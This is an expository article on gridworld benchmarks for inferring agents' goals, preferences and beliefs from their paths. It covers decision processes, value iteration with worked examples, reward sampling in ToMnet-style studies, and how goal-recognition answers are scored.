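# Benchmarks for inferring other agents' goals from their behaviour in gridworlds

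## The task and the ideas it rests on

Goal-inference benchmarks test whether a system can work out what an agent is trying to reach by watching it move. In the gridworld version, the agent moves one cell at a time through a small grid of square cells containing walls and objects. For example, an agent might start three steps from a green object in an eleven-by-eleven maze with four coloured objects. It walks past the green object and around a wall to an orange one, twelve steps from where it began. In a second maze, the walls and objects are in new places, and the agent starts right beside the green object. The system has to predict which object the agent will go for.

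Orange is the natural answer. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built scenes like this to test a neural network. The actor is the agent that moves, and the observer is the system that watches and answers. The observer is given the actor's path through the first maze and the layout of the second, but is not told the actor's goal.

The answer would be much less certain if the actor had stopped at the green object in the first maze, because it might value green most or it might take whatever is closest. Rabinowitz and colleagues mixed both kinds of actor into one population, so the observer had to work out which kind it was watching.

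### Decision processes

These tasks use the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. A state *s* is a full description of the world at one moment. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, equate the states of a gridworld with its cells, which is enough when only the actor moves. If objects can vanish or change places, the state has to include their positions too. An action *a* is one of a few moves; Rabinowitz and colleagues allow up, down, left, right and stay. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. In most of these mazes it is deterministic, so a step left takes the actor one cell left unless a wall is in the way. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

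A reward is a number that the actor receives after a step, and the reward function R says how much each outcome is worth and what each step costs. Adding up the rewards from now until the end gives the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return. With γ = 1, a reward adds the same amount whenever it arrives. Rabinowitz and colleagues set γ to 1 for the actors in the opening scene and penalised them for every move, so the penalty is the only reason for those actors to hurry.

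A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, and an optimal actor follows such a policy. Rabinowitz and colleagues computed their optimal policies with value iteration, which finds the highest expected return from every state by repeatedly updating its estimates.

These definitions are enough to say exactly what the detour in the first maze shows. Write c for the cost of a step. Going to green earns r(green) − 3c, and going to orange earns r(orange) − 12c. An optimal actor makes the longer trip only if

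r(orange) − r(green) ≥ 9c.

In the experiment, object rewards lay between 0 and 1. Most actors lost 0.01 per move, so if one of them took the detour, orange must be worth at least 0.09 more to it than green. A fifth of the actors lost 0.5 per move. For them the gap would have to be at least 4.5, which is impossible, so a single detour of this length proves that the actor is not in this group. A short walk to the nearest object is much weaker evidence, since both kinds of actor will often take one.

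The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats everything outside the agent as its environment, which produces the rewards. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead assign the reward function and the discount to the actor, leaving the maze with only its states, actions and transitions. Two actors can then have different goals in the same maze, and an actor can keep its goals when it moves to another maze. Without this, the observer could learn nothing from the first path that applies to the second maze.

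In the opening scene the actor sees the whole maze. In a partially observable Markov decision process it sees only part of the world and must act on an estimate of the rest. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is the usual reference for this version. It adds an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability that the actor sees o when action a has brought it to state s′. Some of Rabinowitz and colleagues' actors, for example, saw only a window of five cells by five around themselves. Such an actor needs a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and it revises that belief after each step:

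b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum carries the old belief forward through the move, and the factor in front reweights it by what the actor now sees. In a maze without chance events, this means ruling out every arrangement of objects that the current view contradicts. The observer typically sees the whole grid, so it can know that an actor holds what researchers call a false belief. But it has to infer the actor's reward function and field of view, among other things.

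### Goals, preferences, rewards and beliefs

In everyday speech, what an agent "wants" can mean several things, including a goal or a preference. A goal is an outcome the agent is pursuing now, such as reaching the orange object in a maze. A preference is a lasting ranking or weighting of outcomes. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) distinguishes general preferences, which hold across situations, from goals and beliefs, which arise anew in each one.

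A reward function contains more than either, because it specifies how much better one outcome is than another and how that difference compares with the penalty for moving. Given a map, it determines the goal, and the goal can change with the map. If walls seal off the orange object, an actor with the same rewards will head for its second choice. But different reward functions can produce the same goal and the same path. Baker and colleagues' model actor is penalised for every move until it reaches its goal and gets no reward for arriving, while Rabinowitz and colleagues' actors do get a reward on arrival. Both kinds walk the shortest path, so an observer cannot tell from the path which scheme produced it.

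A belief is about how the world is, regardless of what the actor wants. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) separates beliefs from preferences in a simulation of pedestrians, who can visit 24 places in six categories. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. For each trip, the simulator draws a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then draws a destination from the places in that category that the pedestrian believes are open, and sends it there by a nearly shortest route. All the places are in fact open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. If a pedestrian stops visiting its favourite place because it believes the place is closed, its preferences have not changed.

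The opening scene reveals the actor's goal in the first maze, because the actor reaches it at the end of the path. It also shows that the actor prefers orange to green by at least the penalty for nine steps. The rest of the ranking remains partly unknown, since the actor might value a blue object fifteen steps away slightly more than the orange one, but not enough to justify the extra steps. The full reward function can't be recovered from the path, because doubling every reward and every step penalty would produce the same path.

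The scene gives an observer no information about the actor's beliefs, because an actor that sees the whole maze cannot be wrong about it. If the actor has a narrow field of view, even the conclusion about green and orange no longer holds, since the actor may have passed the green object without seeing it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) includes a test that depends on what the actor has seen. The actor moves between rooms in search of lunch and can tell whether a restaurant is open only from certain rooms. It walks to the third room, where the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one, although the Mexican one is also open. This path fits a clear ranking of Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican if the Japanese restaurant is closed, but no strong ranking if it is open.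 To infer the preference correctly, the observer has to track what the actor knew at each step.

### Theory of mind and the inverse problem

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the general ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to recognise that those states may differ from one's own. In an example from Mao and colleagues, someone walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again, and an onlooker concludes that the person is hungry. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) treats the ability as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. This makes it testable, because an experimenter can supply an action and a desire and ask for the missing belief.

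The term is less settled for machines. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) criticises the field for building systems without first defining what they were supposed to have. Researchers also disagree about what counts as understanding another agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues judge that understanding by how useful it is for prediction and planning, and do not require it to match the agent's inner workings. Doering and colleagues also want a model that can predict what an agent would do if its beliefs or preferences were different, so the model needs beliefs and preferences that someone can change separately. An observer that passes the orange-object test could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

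Computer scientists study a version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a high return under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually assuming that the agent behaves optimally or nearly so. Mao and colleagues, who describe mental-state inference as inverse reinforcement learning, warn that people often choose less than optimally because they have limited information, time and cognitive capacity, and that existing frameworks do not properly account for this.

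In the closely related idea of inverse planning, from cognitive science, an observer considers which goals or beliefs would lead a planner to take the observed actions, and weighs the candidates by Bayes' rule. Baker and colleagues compare this with vision, which some researchers describe as inverse graphics because it works back from an image to the scene that produced it. In both cases many causes fit the same evidence, so the observer needs prior assumptions about which causes are likely.

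### Why the actors are synthetic

Records of where people went don't show what they wanted or believed, and asking them is slow and not always reliable. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier systems trained to infer mental states stayed in controlled settings because labels for mental states are expensive. Doering and colleagues point out that, without labels, a test can't distinguish an observer that has inferred a belief from one that has picked up a habit that happens to go along with the belief.

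In a simulator, the experimenter knows each actor's goals because they wrote its reward function. They can also generate as many actors and mazes as they want, and make comparisons that would be impossible with people, such as running the same actor twice from the same moment, once with the objects in their original places and once with them swapped.

An agent's beliefs are harder to establish than its rewards. Doering and colleagues set each pedestrian's beliefs by hand, and those beliefs directly affect its choice of destination. Rabinowitz and colleagues' actors with a limited view were trained neural networks, and nobody had specified their beliefs. The researchers trained the networks to report where they estimated each object to be, and used the reports as labels. The reports did not drive the actors' moves, so they are weaker evidence of what an actor "believed" than a reward table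 is of what it was built to seek.

The alternative is to score an observer against human onlookers. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) measure how closely a model's ratings follow those of human participants, arguing that graded social judgments have no true answer to check against. An observer scored this way does well if it shares people's mistakes, and can lose marks if it applies the evidence more strictly than people do.

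### From people to language models

This work began with studies of human observers. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled how people infer an agent's goal and predict what it will do in new situations. In their 2009 study, they tested inverse planning as a theory of how people infer goals. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a grid maze 17 cells wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. In later experiments by Baker's group, a student looks for lunch among food trucks that may be out of sight, and the viewer judges both what the student likes and what the student expects to find.

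In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues used the same kind of gridworld to test whether a neural network, which they named ToMnet, could learn to model actors from their behaviour alone, without a hand-written theory of how actors plan. They left the comparison with human judgment for later work.

By 2025 researchers were testing language models as observers. Gelpí and colleagues describe their restaurants to the model in text. Ying and colleagues show vision-language models pictures of the food trucks, an astronaut crossing difficult terrain, and a set of mazes with locked doors. In the gridworld that Zhang and colleagues use, an agent carries one coloured block towards another, and the model must name both blocks before they meet.

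A benchmark of this kind has the same parts whatever the observer. It needs maps, a rule for placing the walls and objects, and actors, each with a reward function and a way of turning it into moves. The designer then chooses the observations (how much of each path the observer sees) and the questions, which may be about the next move, the final object, the goal or a belief. Finally, the answers are scored against the simulator's record or human ratings.

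A careless choice in one part can spoil the others. If the maps always put an actor's favourite object nearest to it, an observer that names the nearest object will get full marks without inferring anything. Baker and colleagues anticipated this sort of shortcut. They formulated a simple rule, that the goal is probably whatever the actor last moved towards, and included paths on which that rule and inverse planning give different answers.

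## How optimal behaviour is generated

A program generates the data for such a benchmark by repeating five steps. It samples a map, samples a reward function for the actor, computes the actor's best policy on that map, lets the actor walk until it reaches an object or runs out of time, and stores the path with the labels that the observer will have to infer. The program has to compute a new policy whenever the walls and objects change, even if the actor is the same.

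Rabinowitz and colleagues used these settings for their goal-seeking actors:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Grid | 11 × 11 cells |
| Walls | 0 to 4, each between two random endpoints, diagonals allowed |
| Objects | four, in random cells; stepping on one ends the episode |
| Object rewards | Dirichlet distribution, concentration 0.01 |
| Cost of a step | 0.01 (0.5 for a fifth of the actors in the last experiment) |
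| Penalty for walking into a wall | 0.05 |
| Discount | 1 |
| Time limit | 31 steps |
| Equally good moves | random choice among them |

Several of these numbers have a large effect on how hard the observer's task is.

### Drawing the map

Walls affect how early an observer can infer an actor's goal from its path. On an open grid, an actor that moves up and to the right could be heading for any object in that part of the map. In a maze without loops, there is only one direct route between any two cells, so a turn at a junction rules out every object down the other branches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses language models as actors, has grids 7 to 15 cells across with six wall densities, from fully open to loop-free, and ten random grids for each combination of size and density. The mazes of Rabinowitz and colleagues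 have at most four walls, so they are towards the open end of this range.

Random walls sometimes shut the actor in. If only one object is enclosed with it, the best plan is to take that object whatever its value, because doing so ends the episode and stops the step penalties. If no object is within reach, the actor loses 0.01 per step until the time limit, for a total of 0.31. In both cases, the actor's path gives no information about its preferences.

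### Drawing the rewards

A Dirichlet distribution splits a fixed total at random. Here the total is 1, and each object's reward is its share. The probability density of a split is

p(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄) ∝ (r₁ r₂ r₃ r₄)^(α − 1),

where α is the concentration. At α = 1 every split is equally likely, and larger values favour even splits. At 0.01 the density rises steeply as a share approaches zero, so almost the whole total usually goes to one object. For about 87 per cent of actors the favourite object is worth more than 0.99, and for about 94 per cent it is worth more than 0.9.

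Distance can rarely outweigh a gap that large. Within the 31-step limit, the favourite can be at most 30 steps further away than another object, which adds at most 0.30 to the penalty for reaching it. Only about 2 per cent of actors have first and second choices with values within 0.30 of each other. With a concentration of 1, about 66 per cent would, and the observer would often have to weigh how much an actor likes an object against how far away it is.

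Nearly every actor therefore wants just one object, so inferring its preference means choosing among four, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The detour in the opening scene showed only that orange was worth at least 0.09 more than green, but an observer that knows this population can assume the gap is close to 1. The rest of the ranking hardly matters. If walls cut off the favourite, the actor usually takes the nearest of the other three objects, because they are worth so little that their values differ by less than the penalty for a single step.

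This also weakens the test on held-out actors. Each one has a reward function the observer has never seen, but it behaves almost exactly like one of four kinds of actor the observer saw many times in training. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, make the related criticism that when training and test episodes come from the same distribution, as they did for Rabinowitz's group, it is hard to tell how abstract or flexible an observer's understanding is.

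Other designers have chosen rewards differently. Mao and colleagues describe a later network called ToMnet+, whose actors choose among four social goals, with rewards taken from ten-point ratings in a questionnaire about social support. Doering and colleagues also use Dirichlet distributions for their pedestrians, but with much higher concentrations that depend on the type of character. The concentrations for their "social athlete" total 12 over six categories, including 4.5 for socialising and 4.0 for exercise. On average, a pedestrian of this type wants to socialise on about 38 per cent of trips and to exercise on about 33 per cent. The simulator draws a new category for each trip, so the observer learns little from one trip and has to estimate the proportions from many.

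### Solving for the policy

Once the map and the rewards are fixed, value iteration finds the best policy. It keeps a number V(s) for every state, an estimate of the highest return the actor can still earn from there. The estimates can start at zero. The program then goes through all the states and replaces each estimate using the Bellman update:

V_new(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V_old(s′) ].

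For each action, the bracket adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads, and the update keeps the highest total. In these mazes, each move leads to one known cell and γ is 1, so the bracket is the reward for the move plus the old value of the next cell.

A corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, is small enough to work through by hand. Object A is in cell 0 and is worth 0.02. Object B is in cell 6 and is worth 0.98. Every step costs 0.01, including the step onto an object and a step spent standing still. The two end cells need no estimates because the episode is over once the actor arrives. The other five change as follows:

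| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sweep 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sweep 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sweep 4 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Sweep 5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In the first sweep, only cell 5 is close enough to B for B to affect its value. After that, B's effect spreads one cell to the left per sweep. A sixth sweep would change nothing, so these values are exact.

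*Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) gives the usual rule for when the program should stop, which is when the largest change in any state's value during a sweep falls below a small threshold. The program has to check every state. Cell 2, for example, has a value of 0.00 after both the second and the third sweep, so a program that checked only that cell would stop then, although the true value is 0.94.

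With a discount below 1, the threshold comes with a guarantee. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound for the policy that picks the best move according to the current estimates. If no estimate changed by more than ε in the last sweep, that policy's return is within

2εγ / (1 − γ)

of the optimum from every state. For ε = 0.001 this comes to 0.018 at γ = 0.9 and 0.198 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the denominator is zero and the bound says nothing, which would seem to be a problem for actors with a discount of 1.

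In *Label-setting methods for Multimode Stochastic Shortest Path problems on graphs*, Vladimirsky (2007) notes that, for a maze without chance events, value iteration reaches the exact values in at most as many sweeps as there are non-final states, which is five in the corridor. This holds if the actor can't profit from moving in circles and can reach an exit from every state. The step cost ensures the first condition. Walls that trap the actor can violate the second, and then the estimates in the sealed area fall by 0.01 per sweep forever. One remedy is to run exactly 31 sweeps, one for each step the actor has, which gives a sealed cell its correct value of −0.31.

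When moves can fail at random, value iteration may never reach the exact costs. Vladimirsky's example has two states. Every step costs C and leads to the exit or the other state with equal probability, so the true cost from either state is 2C. Starting from zero, the estimates go C, 1.5C, 1.75C and so on, approaching 2C without reaching it. For such problems without a discount, *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) derives bounds on the remaining error, which work best when every step costs the same. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) also allows a discount of exactly 1 and lets the change permitted at stopping differ between states. Designers of a small deterministic maze need neither, since they can run value iteration until a sweep changes nothing.

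Solving a maze also takes so little computation that a designer can solve a new one for every episode. An 11 × 11 grid with four objects has at most 117 cells that need a value, and each has five actions to compare. One sweep therefore takes at most 585 comparisons, and 31 sweeps take about 18,000. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the work per sweep can in general grow with the square of the number of states, but here each action leads to only one next cell.

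The last step is to turn the values into actions. The value of taking action *a* and behaving optimally afterwards is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

and an optimal actor picks an action with the highest Q. In cell 2 of the corridor, going right has a Q of 0.94. Going left has a Q of 0.92, since after one wrong step the actor can still turn round and walk to B. The correct moves often appear before the correct values do. After the fourth sweep the best move is already right in every cell, although the estimate for cell 1 is still wrong.

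For these mazes, the whole calculation comes to

V(s) = maxₖ [ rₖ − c · dₖ(s) ],

where rₖ is the reward for object k, c is the cost of a step and dₖ(s) is the length of the shortest route to that object that touches no other object on the way. The actor subtracts the cost of each trip from its reward and takes the best trip. A shortest-path search such as Dijkstra's algorithm would find the same answer with less work, but value iteration carries over unchanged to worlds where moves can fail.

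### What the time settings do

With a discount of 1 and no step cost, every route that eventually reached the favourite object would be equally good, so an actor that chose at random among its best moves would wander around the maze. A discount below 1 would make the actor hurry even without a step cost, but its choice would then depend on the ratio between the objects' rewards, whereas with a discount of 1 and a step cost it depends on the difference. In the opening scene, where green is three steps away and orange twelve, an actor with γ = 0.9 and no step cost would go for orange only if it were worth at least 2.6 times as much as green.

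Which behaviour is optimal depends on the discount factor and the time limit. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three possible first actions. One is best over a horizon of five steps, another under a discount factor of 0.9, and the third if the aim is to maximise long-run average reward.

The 31-step limit rarely affects an actor that has an object within reach, because crossing an open 11 × 11 grid from corner to corner takes only 20 steps. The wall penalty matters even less, because an optimal actor that sees the whole maze has no reason to walk into a wall when standing still incurs a smaller penalty.

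### Greedy actors

With a penalty of 0.01 per step, almost every actor crosses the maze to reach its favourite object. A fifth of the actors instead have a penalty of 0.5 per step. Rabinowitz and colleagues call these actors greedy because they generally go for the closest object.

To see why, suppose the actor in the corridor starts in cell 2, two steps from A and four from B, with the same rewards as before.

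| Cost of a step | Going to A | Going to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.00 | 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.02 − 1.00 = −0.98 | 0.98 − 2.00 = −1.02 | A |

Both actors value B 49 times as highly as A, but they walk in opposite directions. The greedy actor loses reward on either trip, so it picks the trip with the smaller loss. Standing still also carries a penalty of 0.5 per step. Without that penalty, the greedy actor would never leave cell 2.

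The actor switches at a step cost of 0.48, so a cost of 0.5 is only just high enough to make it switch. A greedy actor's preferences still sometimes affect its behaviour. From cell 3, with both objects three steps away, it goes to B. It will also walk one step further for its favourite if the favourite is worth at least 0.5 more than the nearer object. For two extra steps, the difference would have to be at least 1, which is impossible because rewards are strictly between 0 and 1.

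A walk to the nearest object is hard to interpret when 20 per cent of the actors are greedy. About a quarter of the ordinary actors, who make up the other 80 per cent, happen to have their favourite as the nearest object. They also account for about 20 per cent of the population, so an actor that walks to the nearest object is about equally likely to be greedy or ordinary.

The design uses only two values for the step penalty, one fifty times the other. An observer can therefore do well by sorting actors into two groups, without learning how an actor would trade reward against distance at a penalty between those two.

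### Walking the path and storing it

The program now places the actor in its starting cell and follows the policy. On an open grid there is often more than one best move. For example, an object three cells to the right and four cells up can be reached by 35 shortest routes. If the program always listed "up" first and took the first best move, it would produce only one of these routes, and an observer could learn the program's move order instead of anything about goals. Choosing at random among the best moves can produce all 35, but not equally often, because the program chooses one move at a time rather than a whole route. If the object is one cell to the right and two up, the route that starts to the right comes up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each.

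The same problem affects goal recognition, where the observer picks the actor's goal from a list. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's standard datasets inherit a bias from the planning programs that made them. They generated five different plans for each goal and tested an established recogniser on all of them. With half of the actions hidden, the recogniser found the right goal for only one of the five plans in one block-stacking puzzle. Across the dataset, with the same share hidden, 90 per cent of the goals it selected were correct when it had to succeed on at least one of the five plans, and 54 per cent when it had to succeed on all five. The stricter requirement was bound to lower the score, but a recogniser that didn't depend on the particular plan would have lost much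 less.

Designers also have to decide when a recording ends. Rabinowitz and colleagues end it when the actor reaches an object, so a complete path shows which object the actor chose on that map. *GRAIL* (2026), a goal-recognition method tested in the gridworld library MiniGrid, uses recordings of a fixed length that continue after the actor has reached its goal. Its dataset has only ten paths per goal, seven for training and three for testing.

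The program can store with each path the reward function, the step cost and the object the actor finally took. It also has the whole policy, so it can record the probability of every move as well as the move the actor made. If two moves are equally good, the correct prediction is then 50 per cent for each.

### Other ways of making actors

The simplest alternative is an actor without goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues began with actors that choose among the five moves with fixed probabilities, whatever the maze looks like. They drew those probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution as well, with concentrations from 0.01, where an actor may nearly always go left, up to 3, where its moves are much more mixed. Such actors are useful because a short formula gives the ideal prediction. If an observer has seen N moves, n of them to the left, it should predict "left" with probability

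(n + α) / (N + 5α).

After a single move to the left, the probability that the next move is also to the left is 96 per cent for α = 0.01 and 25 per cent for α = 3. The experimenters can compare a network's predictions with these numbers, but predicting these actors does not test whether an observer understands goals.

A designer who wants goal-seeking actors that make mistakes can have them choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), using the optimal Q-values. These are the Boltzmann-rational actors that many inverse-planning observers assume. How often such an actor errs depends on the step penalty as well as on β. In cell 2 of the corridor, the Q-values of right and left differ by only 0.02, the penalty for two wasted steps. If the actor chooses only between those two moves, it goes right 55 per cent of the time at β = 10 and 88 per cent at β = 100. Kaelbling and colleagues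 discuss the same rule as a way for learning agents to explore, and note that it works less well when the values of the actions are close.

Doering and colleagues avoid this by randomising the choice of route instead of each step. Their simulator lists the shortest routes to the destination and draws one by a Boltzmann rule, so a pedestrian commits to a fairly direct route.

Training networks takes far more computation than value iteration, which solves a maze in thousands of comparisons. For their later experiments, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 networks by reinforcement learning for more than 100 million steps. They kept the 20 networks with the highest returns out of every 33 and used half of those to train the observer and half to test it. They then turned each network into four actors by swapping the colours in its input, so that a network trained to seek blue would seek pink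 instead. The 40 test actors in each condition therefore came from only ten separately trained networks.

The advantage of such actors is that nobody specified their behaviour in advance. They learned their own habits, and the researchers describe them as competent but not optimal. The drawback is that the reward function no longer determines what they do. If a network walks past its favourite object, it may not have seen the object, or it may have learned badly.

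In a scripted benchmark, the designers decide what the actor does in each scene. Gandhi and colleagues adapted scenes from experiments with infants to a 10 × 10 grid. Each episode shows eight short trials that establish how an actor behaves, then a test trial with an expected or an unexpected outcome. In one task, a rational actor walks around a barrier to reach an object, while an irrational one follows the same curved path with no barrier in the way. Value iteration with a penalty for each step would never produce that detour without a barrier. The designers also placed the objects so that the preferred one was not consistently nearer or further away, so naming the nearest object would not reliably identify it. They made 1,000 episodes for each of five tasks. Scripts give designers control over a single comparison, but they need a new script for each new question. A planner with a reward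 function can generate the actor's behaviour for any map.

### Why these actors cannot be wrong about the world

An optimal policy is a table with an entry for every state. An actor that sees everything assigns probability 1 to the true state at every step, so it always uses that state's entry. The planner uses the simulator's own transition function, so the actor is also never mistaken about what its moves will do.

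This would hold even if the four objects could trade places without warning. They have 24 possible arrangements, so the table would grow from 121 states to at most 2,904, which is still easy to solve. After a swap, the actor would look up the entry for the new arrangement and head straight for the object's new position, never its old one. A softened policy has the same limitation, because a Boltzmann-rational actor may step the wrong way by chance but not because it believes something false.

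An actor can hold a false belief only if its choices depend on something other than the true state. Rabinowitz and colleagues limited what their trained networks could observe, and Doering and colleagues gave each pedestrian a list of places it believes are open. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the actor is a language model that receives the complete grid as text, including a key, a locked door and a goal, but may still misidentify its current state, value the wrong outcome, or fail to act on its beliefs. With a value-iteration actor, the experimenter can rule out all three errors in advance, but here the researchers had to estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its choices.

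## What the observer is shown, asked and scored on

A stored path can be used in two tests. In one, the designer shows the observer the whole path, perhaps with others by the same actor, and asks what that actor will do on a new map. In the other, called goal recognition, the designer shows only part of the path and asks which of several listed goals the actor was heading for. The opening scene is an example of the first test. It would become goal recognition if the observer saw only a few of the twelve steps towards the orange object and had to pick which of the four objects was the actor's goal.

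The first protocol tests what the observer learns about an individual actor, because the observer has to apply what it learns in one maze to another. Goal recognition treats each path separately, so an observer can do well without learning what the actor usually prefers.

### Predicting one actor on a new map

Rabinowitz and colleagues give the observer past episodes by a single actor, then a state in a new maze as the query. The observer sees every wall, object and move, but not the actor's reward function, policy or identity. The past episodes consist of one complete path in one experiment, up to ten single moves, each from a different maze, in another, and up to five complete paths in the experiment with greedy actors. When the actors are trained networks, the observer also sees the current episode up to a random moment.

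The observer then makes three predictions. The first is a probability for each of the five possible moves. Its loss is

−log π̂(a),

where π̂(a) is the probability that the observer gave to the move the actor really made. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

The second prediction is which object the actor will take. The observer gives each object *k* its own probability ĉₖ, and the loss adds −log ĉₖ for an object the actor takes and −log(1 − ĉₖ) for each one it leaves. If the observer gives all four objects 25 per cent and the actor takes one, these terms sum to 2.25. The four probabilities need not add up to 1, so the observer can also predict that the actor will run out of time and take nothing.

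The third prediction is where the actor will spend the rest of the episode. Researchers call this the successor representation, and for a path that the actor really took it is

SR(s) = (1/Z) Σₖ γᵏ · I(sₜ₊ₖ = s).

The indicator I is 1 if the actor is in cell *s* after *k* more steps and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the cells' shares add up to 1. The observer predicts these shares for discounts of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If the actor has four steps left, its present cell gets 52 per cent at γ = 0.5 but 20 per cent at γ = 0.99, so the low discount mostly reflects the next step or two, while the high one reflects the whole route. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σₛ SR(s) log ŜR(s), where ŜR is the prediction.

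Even a perfect observer can have a loss above zero. If the actor picks at random between two equally good moves, the best possible loss on the next move is 0.69. In the example with four steps left, a perfect prediction of the positions has a loss of about 1.61 at γ = 0.99, because the target is spread almost evenly over five cells.

Of the three, asking which object the agent takes comes closest to asking about its goal. The next move can be easy to predict without knowing the goal, for instance when the agent is in a dead end. Predicting several moves in a row is harder. An observer with an independent 90 per cent chance of predicting each move correctly has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) scores predictions of both single moves and longer sequences, in a gridworld where agents follow ten hand-written programs for patrolling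 or carrying coloured blocks.

Doering and colleagues also ask the observer to infer the mental states. It sees ten past trips by a pedestrian, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It then predicts the destination, the pedestrian's preferences and, for each of the 24 places, whether the pedestrian believes it is open. The pedestrians believe few places are closed, so an observer could get a good score on beliefs by always answering "open". To counter this, the researchers give the belief loss extra weight in training.

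### Recognising a goal from part of a path

A goal-recognition problem consists of a description of the world, a list of candidate goals and a sequence of observations. The observer returns the candidate that best explains the observations. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models this task and asks them to rank all the candidates or assign each a probability. It also notes that "partial observability" means something different here than in a partially observable Markov decision process. In goal recognition, the observer misses part of the path, while the actor may see the whole world.

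Researchers usually show the observer 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 per cent of the path, and *GRAIL* uses as little as 2 per cent. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) removed steps at random from paths in three planning domains, one of them a grid called SkGrid. Paths in SkGrid averaged 12.4 steps, so an observer shown 10 per cent of a path sees about one step.

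Accuracy depends heavily on which steps are kept. A random sample often includes steps near the end of the path, where the goal is obvious, while a prefix stops before the actor gets there. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) tested both in MiniGrid. A recogniser based on the method of Amado and colleagues found the right goal 66 per cent of the time when given a random 30 per cent of each path, but 40 per cent of the time when given the first 30 per cent, and only 58 per cent when given the first 70 per cent. A result "at 30 per cent observability" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the sample was random or a prefix.

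Amado and colleagues also hid the actor's positions and showed only its moves. Under this condition, one of their methods had a precision of 0.23 in the grid, slightly worse than picking one of the four candidate goals at random. They explain that each move is the best choice from about half of the cells, so seeing "up" without a position is of little use for inferring the goal.

Designers also add noise in different ways. Amado and colleagues choose a random step, make the actor take two bad moves and then plan the best route from where it ends up. This adds four moves to the path, two away from the goal and two back. All four are legal, because most planning-based recognisers would rule out every plan after an illegal move. In *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025) instead add bad moves at a set percentage of the states, so a path can have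 many separate detours.

### Scoring an answer with several goals

If two candidate goals explain the observations equally well, a recogniser may return both. Precision (P) is the share of returned goals that are correct. Each problem has one true goal, so recall (R) is the share of problems where the returned goals include it. The F-score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

Accuracy has two definitions. In planning-based work such as *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), it is the rate at which the true goal is among those returned, which is the same as recall here. Returning every candidate would guarantee 100 per cent, so these papers also report the spread, the average number of goals returned. Amado and colleagues use the definition from machine learning, which treats each candidate as a separate yes-or-no judgment and gives credit for rejecting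 wrong ones. With four candidates, the scores for a single problem are:

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F-score | Accuracy (yes-or-no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The true goal and a wrong one | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All four candidates | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| One wrong goal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

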